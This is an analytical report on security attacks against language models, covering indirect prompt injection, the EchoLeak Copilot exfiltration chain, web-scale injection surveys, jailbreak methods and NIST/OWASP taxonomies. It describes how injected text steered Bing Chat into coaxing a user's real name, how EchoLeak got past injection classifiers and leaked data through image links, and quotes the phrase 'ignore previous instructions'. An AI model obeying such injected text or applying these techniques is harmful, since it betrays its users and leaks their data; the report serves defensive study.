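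Active attackers can leave evidence. A malicious server has to send its altered parameters to the victim, and *TIGER* (2026) notes that participants who can audit the model may detect this. The defence proposed in *TriShield* (2026) likewise assumes that participants can inspect the parameters they receive and change how they train. An isolated participant could discover the attack by comparing its parameters with those of other participants.

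A malicious participant may be harder to catch. In the experiment with ten participants, the attack changed the average benchmark score of eight of the nine models by at most 0.6 percentage points, so routine performance tests would probably miss it. The score of the ninth, Llama 3.2 1B, fell from 52.8% to 49.0%. The server could look for suspicious updates instead, but secure aggregation, which protects participants from a curious server, would also hide the individual updates from an honest one.

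## Indirect prompt injection and how the instructions reach the model

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that becomes part of the model's input, such as a web page or an email. The attacker doesn't need an account with the service, or to tamper with the model's parameters as a malicious participant in federated learning must.

### Why a model can take data for instructions

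When a mail assistant summarises today's messages, its language model reads them in the same text as the system prompt and the user's request. Tags mark where each part begins, but the model has only learned from training how to treat those tags. Nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat an email purely as data, the way a programmer can make a database treat a customer's name as data whatever characters it contains.

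Ordinary emails often contain instructions, such as a colleague's request to send a report by Friday, and a useful summary has to include them. Deleting every instruction from incoming mail therefore wouldn't solve the problem of indirect prompt injection. The model has to interpret these requests without acting on them, unless the user wants it to.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. Until then, most people had assumed the attacker was the user typing the prompt.

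### Passive and active delivery

The paper describes four ways to deliver an injection:

- Passive: the attacker leaves text where the application will retrieve it, such as on a web page that ranks highly in searches, in a public code library or in a collection of documents.
- Active: the attacker sends the text to the victim, for example in an email that an assistant or an automated spam detector will process.
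- User-driven: the attacker tricks the user into entering the text. Someone might copy a paragraph from the attacker's website, unaware that it carries extra instructions, and paste it into a chatbot.
- Hidden: the attacker disguises the text, for example by encoding it, putting it in an image, or using a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

Hiding isn't really a separate route, because a disguised instruction still has to arrive in a page, an email or the user's own message.

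Greshake and colleagues use "passive" in an unusual sense. A web page that makes a search assistant give false summaries affects the assistant's operation, as does an email containing the same instructions, so both attacks are active in the network-security sense and by the interference test. Their distinction is closer to the contact test, because an attacker using a web page waits for the assistant to fetch it, while one using email delivers the instructions. A security team that read "passive" as "eavesdropping" would underestimate the web-page attacker, who may be able to control what the assistant does.

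### Six threats and what the 2023 experiments showed

Greshake and colleagues list the threats separately from the delivery routes, so that the list can outlast particular techniques. They demonstrated at least one attack of each kind:

| Threat | What the injected text made the system do | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Coax a user into revealing their real name | Bing Chat and a mock application |
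| Fraud | Promise a free gift card and send the user to a phishing page | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Recommend malicious links | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Forward the injection to everyone in the address book, like a computer worm | Mock email application |
| Intrusion | Fetch new orders from the attacker, or save the injection in memory for later sessions | Mock application |
| Intrusion | Suggest code of the attacker's choosing | GitHub Copilot |
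| Manipulated content | Give false summaries, deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, or avoid one newspaper | Bing Chat |
| Availability | Work on pointless tasks until the request timed out, or corrupt its own search queries | Bing Chat |

Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, ran on GPT-4. The researchers reached it through a sidebar in the Edge browser that could read the page on screen. They put their instructions in invisible comments on pages stored on their own computers so that nobody else could retrieve them. The mock applications used OpenAI models with imitation tools for searching, sending email and storing notes.

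In one session, the injected text instructed Bing Chat to find out the user's name and be persuasive without raising suspicion, but did not suggest how. A researcher playing the user asked about tomorrow's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. After the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. It later offered a link to an "exclusive" website, with a code based on the name.

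These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible on products of early 2023, but not how often they would have worked. Greshake and colleagues report no success rates, which they argue are hard to measure in open-ended conversations. The attack on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, was much less effective in larger programs.

The list also mixes purposes with methods. Someone who takes remote control of an assistant, or plants an injection in its memory, presumably does so to steal or falsify something. Intrusion and the worm therefore fit better under strategy, while information gathering, fraud, manipulated content and availability are attackers' purposes.

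### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Greshake and colleagues had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. In 2025, the security firm Aim Security announced that its research group, Aim Labs, had found a way to steal data through Copilot. The vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, became known as EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

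To answer a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files and chat history and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can send an employee an email. The attack and its repair went through four stages:

1. Delivery. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft had classifiers that were supposed to keep injected prompts away from the model, but Aim Labs got past them by wording the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioning AI.
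2. Retrieval. The email has no effect until Copilot selects it as relevant to a question. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with sections on several subjects that employees ask about, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each.
3. Disclosure. The instructions make the model pick the most sensitive information in its input and build it into the web address of an image. When the user's browser tries to load the image, the information travels to the attacker's server. Microsoft removed external links from answers and limited where images could come from, but Aim Labs found a link format that the removal missed and a Microsoft Teams service that passed the request on.
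4. Fix. Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft runs the service.

The discoverers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, although the attack works only if the employee asks Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. The attacker could then reach whatever was in the model's input at that moment, including the chat history and any retrieved files, but not everything the employee could open.

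No account reports that criminals used the flaw. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and marks it as not exploited. Ravia writes that Aim Labs knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft confirmed there were none. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls this the first "real-world" exploit of its kind but also notes that there were no attacks in the wild, so "real-world" refers to the product. Much of this evidence comes from Microsoft, which runs the service and is best placed to search its records for earlier attacks.

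Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack on a language-model application that adversaries could weaponize. Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of data thefts already seen in a dozen products. Both can be right, because Ravia says earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or tightly limited what the attacker could take.

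EchoLeak also has features of both passive and active delivery, as Greshake and colleagues define them. The attacker sends the email, which is active, but then waits for the assistant to retrieve it, which is passive.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Willison (2024) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, although people often use "prompt injection" for any trick that makes a chatbot misbehave. By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking tries to defeat the safety filters built into the model itself. He argues that an attack isn't prompt injection if it doesn't involve joining trusted and untrusted text.

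The difference is easier to see by asking whose instructions the attacker overrides and who is harmed:

| Attack | Whose instructions the attacker overrides | Who loses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets a chatbot to explain how to make an illegal drug | The model developer's, taught in training | People outside the conversation | Jailbreak |
| A user gets a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules | The shop's | The shop | Direct prompt injection |
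| An email makes an assistant leak confidential files | The user's and the assistant's provider's | The user and their employer | Indirect prompt injection |
| A web page makes a search assistant tell its user something it was trained not to say | The user's and the model developer's | The user | Both |

EchoLeak is a good reason to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. An employee might have a good reason to ask Copilot to quote a confidential file, so a developer wouldn't train the model to refuse that request. Training it to refuse dangerous requests would therefore do little against the attack. Conversely, someone who runs a model on their own computer with no system prompt can jailbreak it even though there is no application to inject anything into.

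Attacks like the one in the last row suggest that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Greshake and colleagues used jailbreak wording in the injection that produced false summaries. They also found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt but followed such prompts when they came from a web page, so injection helped the jailbreak get past a filter.

Willison's joining test doesn't cleanly separate prompt injection from jailbreaking either. A commercial chatbot's provider normally joins a system prompt to whatever the user types, so most jailbreaks of such products would count as prompt injection under the test. The two differ in their targets, but one message can have both targets. Many organisations group the terms. Google, for example, describes a user who jailbreaks a chatbot as performing a "direct injection". Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS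 Jailbreaking*, explains that he regarded jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a discussion on X changed his mind.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection may also share a cause. Willison has since discussed research on "role confusion", in which a model misjudges whether text comes from, say, its developer or a stranger. The researchers found that models rely partly on style. When they rewrote the attackers' text to look less like the format expected for a given role, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. One of their examples is a jailbreak that combines a request for help making a drug with an invented exception to the rules. They also consider role confusion a key obstacle to stopping prompt injection.

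Recording the two labels separately is therefore better than choosing between them. An incident report can cover both whether untrusted text took over an application and whether the model produced something its developer had trained it to refuse.

### Injections on the public web

By 2026, researchers had begun to count injections outside the laboratory. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, some of them in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two search services that scan the internet for connected machines brought the total to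 15,387 injections.

| Apparent objective | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI programs | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

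Some injections have more than one objective, so the rows add up to more than the total. The most common wording, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, and half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page.

Website operators wrote 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Many seem to want scrapers to leave their pages alone, so it is debatable whether their injections are attacks. Khodayari and colleagues class garbage prompts as offensive and copyright notices as defensive, but an operator could use either to keep a scraper away. Google found a page that lured AI programs into an endless stream of text and classified it as deterrence rather than malicious.

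Khodayari and colleagues also found jailbreak-style wording in 43% of injections, but this wording doesn't show that the injections were meant to elicit forbidden content. A prompt can contain an instruction to drop all restrictions followed by a request for random numbers.

Google scanned several editions of the same archive and found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and experiments. It found few attempts at theft and no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the importance of that rise is hard to tell without the underlying counts. For example, adding four cases to the 13 thefts above would be a rise of about 30%.

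Other security companies report more serious activity. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, said in March 2026 that it had confirmed active abuse on live websites through its monitoring and had documented 22 techniques, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*.

Both scans of Common Crawl probably missed the most careful attackers. They searched for known phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", whereas the EchoLeak email was written to look like advice to an employee. They also could not detect injections in private email or on pages that show them only to AI visitors. The counts are therefore a lower limit, and the typical injection may be less crude than they suggest.

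### How well defences hold

Greshake and colleagues doubted in 2023 that any defence would be foolproof. A second model could remove instructions from retrieved text, but one capable enough to detect disguised instructions may also follow them, while a simpler one may miss them. A supervisor could instead check for signs of an attack without reading the retrieved text. It might detect a scam, but it couldn't identify a false summary without checking the source.

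Khodayari and colleagues measured how often models resist without such help. They took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials:

| Models | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
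| Medium open models | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large open models | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed models | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The format of the page affected the results at least as much as the choice of model. Models followed 3.9% of injections when they received a page as plain text, but 1.1% when they received its HTML code. The code shows that a passage is hidden or sits in an unusual place, and converting the page to plain text removes those clues. The comparison is imperfect because a fifth of the HTML trials ended in errors, mainly when pages were too long for the model. Plain text also leaves out HTTP headers, so models reading plain text could not have followed injections placed in them.

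In six trials, the model warned about the hidden instruction but carried it out anyway, for example by switching to German.

A determined attacker could succeed more than once in 100 attempts, despite these low rates, because the injections were mostly crude and hadn't been adapted to the models in the test. Someone who finds wording that works can also reuse it, as Aim Labs could have done with Copilot. The experiment tested only summaries, not complete assistants, whose tools can make a successful injection more harmful and whose additional defences can make one less likely.

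An application's designer can also limit what a successful injection achieves. Willison warns about systems that combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents thefts like EchoLeak. For example, an assistant that can't load images from outside addresses or create links to them has fewer ways to leak a file, even if it obeys the attacker. Blocking these routes doesn't protect the user from a false summary, because the attacker only needs the assistant to read the text.

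## A list of 56 language-model attacks sorted by purpose

Mansour Bahar and Wazan list 56 attacks on language models in seven groups of eight. The groups are meant to sort attacks by purpose, but several reflect the attacker's method or access instead. Each attack appears under only one heading, although a single message can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

### Eight criteria and seven groups

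Mansour Bahar and Wazan first collected eight criteria from earlier taxonomies. Most are familiar: the attacker's knowledge, the stage at which the attack happens, the security property it violates, what the attacker controls, whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and whether the strategy is passive or active. Another is the type of data, with categories such as images, text, audio and "cybersecurity". Cybersecurity is a field rather than a type of data, and systems within it can use data from the other categories, as a spam filter does when it classifies text.

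The remaining criterion is purpose, which can be evasion, jailbreaking, prompt injection, membership inference, model extraction, or poisoning (including backdoors). The list has seven groups because it splits jailbreaks into white-box and black-box attacks.

If purpose means what the attacker wants to achieve, some of these answers don't fit. Poisoning is a method, since an attacker can tamper with training data to cause an outage, get one message past a filter or make a model comply with forbidden requests. Prompt injection is also a method, because its purpose depends on the injected instructions. White-box and black-box jailbreaks have the same purpose and differ only in access, which the paper already covers under the attacker's knowledge.

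Mansour Bahar and Wazan define model extraction as recreating or stealing a model's functionality, but none of the eight entries in that group does this. Seven recover training text or personal data, and the eighth, Output2Prompt, recovers hidden prompts.

A 2023 paper by Lukas and others on leaks of personal information appears under both extraction and inference, so the list has 55 distinct works. At least two of these, a benchmark for studying backdoors and a general framework for describing prompt injections, are not single attacks.

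### Six works sorted again

Here are six works from the list, sorted by what the attacker wants:

| Work | Group in the list | What the attacker wants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that extracts memorised details about people | Black-box jailbreak | Personal data | Stolen information |
| Lukas and others | Extraction and inference | Personal data | Stolen information |
| Output2Prompt | Extraction | A hidden prompt | Stolen information |
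| JudgeDeceiver, which targets a model that compares answers | Prompt injection | A verdict for the attacker's answer | Wrong output |
| Retrieval poisoning, which plants misleading documents for a model to look up | Poisoning | False answers | Wrong output |
| CodeBreaker, a backdoor in a programming assistant | Poisoning | Security flaws in other people's code | Wrong output |

The six works came from five groups but have only two purposes. A developer who wants to protect personal data can now find the first two works together. JudgeDeceiver resembles the spammer's attack on a filter because both attackers want an automated decision in their favor.

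Attacks sorted by purpose still need to be sorted by method. Retrieval poisoning and CodeBreaker both aim to produce a wrong output, but only CodeBreaker depends on planting a backdoor. Cleaning the training data wouldn't stop retrieval poisoning, which uses misleading documents that the model looks up later. These documents reach the model in a way that is closer to how the EchoLeak email does.

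Some works can't be sorted by purpose from their technique alone. DeCop, for example, detects copyrighted text in a model's training data. A publisher could use it to check whether a developer had trained on its books, in which case the "attacker" may be the injured party.

### How jailbreaks work

Jailbreaks make up 16 of the 56 entries. In some, a program searches for text that, when added to a forbidden request, makes the model more likely to comply. With white-box access, the program can use the model's gradients to choose promising changes to the text. Without it, the program can try random changes or use gradients from an open model as a surrogate.

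Other jailbreaks rely on the meaning of the text. The attacker may invent a role for the model to play, split a request into parts that look harmless, or start with innocent questions and escalate over a conversation. Some attackers have another language model write and revise the attempts. That wouldn't require access to the target's parameters, and neither would some entries in the white-box group. For example, the list describes ReNeLLM only as using "generalized and nested jailbreak prompts", which anyone could type into a chat window.

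Automated searches for attacks are less effective against language models than against image classifiers, because an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount and has no formula for harmfulness to maximise. Researchers therefore often maximise a substitute, such as the probability that the reply opens with words of agreement. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random, and report that human experts still find stronger attacks. This makes defences harder to test, because automated searches may miss the strongest attack.

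### Is a jailbreak an evasion attack?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan write that evasion attacks on language models can bypass content filters, and their example of a jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a chatbot's content filter. In both attacks, the attacker changes an input until it crosses a boundary that the model learned in training.

The difference lies in what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists typical goals of evasion, such as getting a classifier to accept a malicious file as benign or an ad-blocker to treat an advertisement as ordinary content. In each case there is a correct label, y, and the attack succeeds if the classifier's answer for the altered input x′ is wrong:

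h(x′) ≠ y

A jailbreak succeeds if the model's reply belongs to the set F of replies that it should never give:

reply(x′) ∈ F

Nobody can write out F in full. F depends on the developer's policy, which other people may dispute. For example, a nurse and a worried parent might both ask about the lethal dose of a medicine, and developers could reasonably disagree about whether a model should answer.

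Evasion isn't always clear-cut either. Several attacks in the evasion group swap words for synonyms or add typos to change how a classifier labels a text. The correct label stays the same only if the change preserves the meaning, which a person may have to check. But once people agree on the label, they can count the classifier's errors. They have to judge every reply to a jailbreak, and Rando and colleagues note that even people struggle with this unless they are experts. For example, someone who knows nothing about explosives can't tell whether a set of instructions for making them would work.

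Early studies judged whether an attack had succeeded by searching replies for particular phrases. Language models now serve as judges, but an attacker may be able to fool them, and a defence may make the same mistakes they do. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful replies and the judge recognises 80. A defence that filters replies in the same way will block those 80, so the measured success rate falls to zero although 20 harmful replies still get through.

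It is also unclear which inputs should count as attacks. A user who supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful reply but learns nothing new.

Some researchers argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than evasion. An image classifier has to apply the label "guacamole" to guacamole but not to a cat, whereas a language model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can ask for the same knowledge in harmless-looking pieces. A rule against giving the complete answer doesn't determine which of those pieces the model should refuse to provide.

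They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say most can still produce harmful content under attack. Comparisons over time are also difficult because developers update closed models without announcing it.

Jailbreaking is therefore better treated as a separate purpose, getting forbidden help, though its methods can resemble evasion. A single attack may involve both. Suppose a provider places a classifier in front of its chatbot to block forbidden requests. Getting such a request past the classifier is evasion, because the classifier's output is wrong according to the provider's own labels. If the attacker also gets the chatbot to answer, that is a jailbreak.

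### Scoring the attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan also wanted to know which attacks developers should fix first. They tested whether four established scoring systems could rank the 56 entries:

- DREAD, which Microsoft developed, averages five scores out of 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) offers fixed options for each factor, such as whether an attacker can work over a network or needs physical access. A formula turns the choices into a score out of 10.
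- The OWASP Risk Rating, from a non-profit organisation for web security, multiplies likelihood by impact. The study used 15 factors, each scored out of 10.
- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to say how urgently to act, from "defer" to "immediate".

OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.2 and the AI search assistant Perplexity each scored every attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan reviewed the systems' reasoning, questioned scores they thought rested on a misunderstanding, and averaged the results.

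For factors with numerical scores, Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured variation by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. DREAD's damage scores varied by less than 10% in five of the seven groups. For factors with fixed options, they used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same answer. If seven of eight attacks get one answer and the eighth gets another, the entropy is only 0.54. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks had the same attack vector, "network". They concluded that the four systems can't adequately distinguish attacks on language models.

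Averaging their published scores for each group gives a more mixed picture:

| Group | DREAD | CVSS | OWASP, confidentiality impact | OWASP, integrity impact | SSVC "immediate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreaks | 6.8 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Black-box jailbreaks | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 6 of 8 |
| Prompt injection | 7.1 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 7 of 8 |
| Evasion | 7.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 7 of 8 |
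| Model extraction | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 8 of 8 |
| Membership inference | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 6 of 8 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 7 of 8 |

The DREAD averages are almost identical, and a developer who followed SSVC would have to treat 47 of the 56 attacks as emergencies. But the OWASP impact scores clearly separate the groups of attacks that steal information from those that cause wrong outputs. CVSS scores for individual attacks also range from 5.3 (medium) to 9.3 (critical), so "minimal variation" describes many of the factors better than it describes the final CVSS scores.

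The jailbreak scores look strange because the list rates white-box jailbreaks as mainly affecting integrity and black-box jailbreaks as mainly affecting confidentiality, even though both aim at forbidden output. The white-box attack GCG scored 5 for confidentiality and 7 for integrity, while GCQ, which the list describes as an enhancement of GCG, scored 7 and 2. An attacker's access to the model might affect how easily an attack succeeds, but it shouldn't change whether the attack mainly harms integrity or confidentiality.

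### Did the scorers cause the uniformity?

The individual scores suggest that they contributed. For every white-box jailbreak, GPT-4o rated the CVSS confidentiality impact "high", while Llama and Perplexity rated it "none". The average was "low", which no scorer had chosen. All eight attacks look alike on this factor because the scorers disagreed about whether it applies.

Averaging also hid disagreements about overall risk. Greshake and colleagues' indirect prompt injection received OWASP scores of 1.5 from GPT-4o, 3.7 from Perplexity and 6.6 from Llama, which averaged to 3.8. GPT-4o's and Llama's scores for this attack differed by 5.1, while the average scores for all eight prompt injections differed by at most 2.5.

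Llama gave three different membership-inference attacks the same values for all 15 OWASP factors, yet the paper reports a total of 4.6 for one and 3.4 for the other two. GPT-4o at first gave two white-box jailbreaks identical OWASP scores. When the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, it changed three factors by one point each. Some of the variation in the results may therefore be due to the researchers asking for it.

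The scorers rated the paper by Lukas and others twice, once as an extraction attack and once as an inference attack, which accidentally tested their consistency. The DREAD, CVSS and SSVC results were the same both times, but the OWASP rating was "high" for extraction and "critical" for inference. The OWASP likelihood was 6.5 in both cases, but three impact factors were one point higher in the inference rating, which raised the impact from 5.7 to 6.1, above the threshold of 6. A security team could give the same work a different priority depending on which group it looked in.

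Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine ordinary software vulnerabilities with official scores. The AI systems exactly reproduced seven of the nine sets of CVSS choices but only one of the nine sets of SSVC choices. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute most of the differences to changes since the original assessments. The agreement on CVSS is weaker evidence because the official scores were public and may have been in the models' training data. The newer attacks on language models had no published scores that the models could have memorized.

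The choice of attacks probably made the scores more uniform too. Mansour Bahar and Wazan favoured attacks from recent research or practical demonstrations, and 53 of the 56 had a proof of concept. SSVC's exploitation factor depends on whether one exists, so it could hardly vary across the sample. The groups also contain similar attacks, such as the seven extraction entries that recover training text or personal data.

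Part of the criticism of the scoring systems is still valid despite these objections. Human experts would also choose "network" for almost any attack on an online chatbot. None of the four systems has a factor specifically for misinformation or biased advice. Mansour Bahar and Wazan reasonably suggest adding such harms, along with success rates and more levels of difficulty.

But uniform scores alone don't show that a scoring system has failed, because eight similar attacks may be about equally dangerous. The study had no independent ranking to compare the scores with. The coefficient of variation can also mislead when the average is small. The OWASP availability scores for evasion attacks are all 0 or 1, yet their coefficient exceeds 50%.

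Another problem is that CVSS rates a flaw in a product, whereas most entries on the list are techniques that could work against many products. The study gave indirect prompt injection a CVSS score of 5.9, but Microsoft gave 9.3 to EchoLeak, which used that technique against one product. A fairer test would have experts score attacks on particular systems, without seeing the group labels, and compare the scores with the harm each attack could do there.

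## The NIST, OWASP and MITRE schemes applied to language models

Security teams can look up attacks on language models in three schemes that their publishers keep updating. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's objective. OWASP ranks the risks to an application. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, follows the attacker's steps from reconnaissance to final damage. Because the schemes are organised differently, the same attack can fall under very different categories in each.

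### Five dimensions in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack along five dimensions:

1. The type of AI system, predictive or generative.
2. The stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens.
3. The attacker's objective, meaning which property of the system the attacker wants to violate.
4. The attacker's capabilities and access.
5. The attacker's knowledge of the system.

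NIST published its first guidelines in January 2024. The March 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, restructured the part on generative AI and added the index of attacks. It appears to be the latest, since an OECD catalogue entry updated in May 2026 still describes it.

The passive–active distinction is not one of the five dimensions, and one index entry can cover attacks of both kinds. Vassilev and colleagues' entry for model extraction, NISTAML.031, includes calculating a model's weights from its answers to queries and recovering them from a device's electromagnetic emissions. It also includes Rowhammer, in which the attacker accesses a computer's memory so intensively that neighbouring cells change. An attacker who records emissions may never send the model anything, while one who uses Rowhammer disturbs the machine.

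### Separate halves for predictive and generative AI

The NIST taxonomy covers predictive and generative AI separately because attackers can exploit them in different ways. Predictive AI assigns categories or numbers, as a spam filter does, and generative AI produces content. Several organisations often build a generative system together. One may collect the data, another train the model and a third build the application, so an attacker can target any of them.

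The generative half has four attacker capabilities instead of six. Control of the training data, control of the model and query access appear in both halves. Indirect prompt injection depends on the fourth, resource control, which lets the attacker change documents or web pages that the model will read while in use.

The two halves overlap because a language model can also do predictive work, as Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a mail provider replaces its spam filter with a language model, and a spammer's advertisement contains a hidden instruction to classify it as legitimate. This attack is both evasion, which the index lists only under predictive AI, and prompt injection, which it lists only under generative AI. An analyst who looked in only one half would miss some of the relevant advice.

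### Why generative AI has a fourth objective

The taxonomy lists three objectives for attacks on predictive systems: availability, integrity and privacy. For generative systems, it adds misuse, which means getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

A spam filter can only label a message "junk" or "legitimate", but a language model learns from a large part of the web and may be able to give dangerous help, such as with making a weapon. Developers therefore add filters or train the model to refuse certain requests, and these safeguards give attackers a new target.

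A jailbreak can succeed without causing an outage or revealing anyone's private data. It is less clear whether a jailbreak violates integrity. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. A model that complies with a request it was trained to refuse seems to meet that definition. But their examples of integrity attacks concern people who rely on the output, such as a user who receives a false summary. A user who jailbreaks a model gets the answer they wanted, and the potential victims are other people.

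Vassilev and colleagues don't divide misuse by subject, because the same techniques often defeat restrictions on many kinds of harmful output. A jailbreak that elicits malware therefore falls in the same category as one that elicits a drug recipe. This grouping suits a developer who has to repair the refusal training.

### What the index separates, and where it slips

In the index, the objectives are headings and the attack methods are entries beneath them. Four methods appear under more than one heading in the generative part:

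| Method | Identifier | Availability | Integrity | Privacy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The repetition is deliberate, because attackers can use one technique for different goals. An incident report can give one code for the method and another for the purpose. It would combine the method code NISTAML.018 with NISTAML.03 (privacy) for a user who extracts a hidden system prompt, and with NISTAML.04 (misuse) for a user who obtains instructions for a weapon. This avoids the problem in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's list, which includes prompt injection among the purposes.

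The numbering is less consistent for other attacks. Data poisoning has one identifier whatever the attacker wants, but model poisoning has three: NISTAML.011 for availability, NISTAML.026 for integrity and NISTAML.051 for supply-chain attacks. "Supply chain" is listed alongside the objectives, although it describes how the attacker gets in. Black-box evasion has a separate number from evasion in general, although what distinguishes it is the attacker's access. A count of incidents by identifier would therefore mix methods with combinations of method, purpose and access.

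The "prompt injection" entry also covers more than its name suggests, because it refers to the pages on direct prompting attacks, which include jailbreaks. Those pages list misuse, privacy and integrity as goals but omit availability, which the index includes. The index gives only one method for misuse, and the body text adds two more. An attacker who can fine-tune a model may remove its refusals, and one who poisons its training data may plant a phrase that works as a jailbreak on any request.

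The generative index omits model extraction. This looks like an oversight, because the body text treats it as a threat to both kinds of system. Vassilev and colleagues give it as an example of a privacy compromise in generative AI and say it requires query access. They also cite Carlini and colleagues' recovery of the hidden width and last layer of commercial language models.

They do so, however, in a section with the identifier NISTAML.038, which the index calls "data extraction". An analyst who followed the index would either classify the theft of a model layer with leaks of training text or use NISTAML.031 from the half on predictive AI. NISTAML.031 describes the attack better. A developer could respond to leaks of training text by removing sensitive records from the training data, but this would not protect the layer.

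### OWASP's ranking of risks

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not address how an organisation should decide which risks to accept. OWASP, the non-profit behind one of the scoring systems that Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested, publishes rankings to help developers set priorities. According to CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, it keeps one list for applications that generate content and another for agents, which take actions with some autonomy. OWASP first published the agent list in December 2025. It updates the lists separately but intends developers to use them together.

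The latest list for language-model applications dates from August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives its entries:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

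Several of these are not attacks. Misinformation includes false answers that a model produces without an attacker's involvement. Sensitive information often leaks because a user typed it in by mistake and the model later showed it to someone else. Excessive agency means an application has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. An attacker can exploit this, but a model can also do damage by misreading an ambiguous request.

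Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). It also overlaps more clearly with the agentic list than any other entry does. A mail assistant that summarises messages and can send replies both generates content and takes actions, so its developer needs to consult both lists.

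OWASP places model extraction under unbounded consumption, which rose from tenth to sixth in its ranking. The entry covers applications that let users make too many requests. An attacker might use the requests to slow the service, run up the owner's bill or clone the model. NIST would divide these attacks between availability and privacy, but OWASP groups them because the same weakness allows all three.

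The grouping helps a developer who can fix the weakness with a quota. OWASP recommends limiting requests from any one source, which could stop a rival with a single account. A limit like this would be much less effective against the distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleges, which used thousands of accounts.

OWASP (2026) links its entries to the NIST and MITRE schemes, so a developer can start with the ranking and then look up the methods in more detail.

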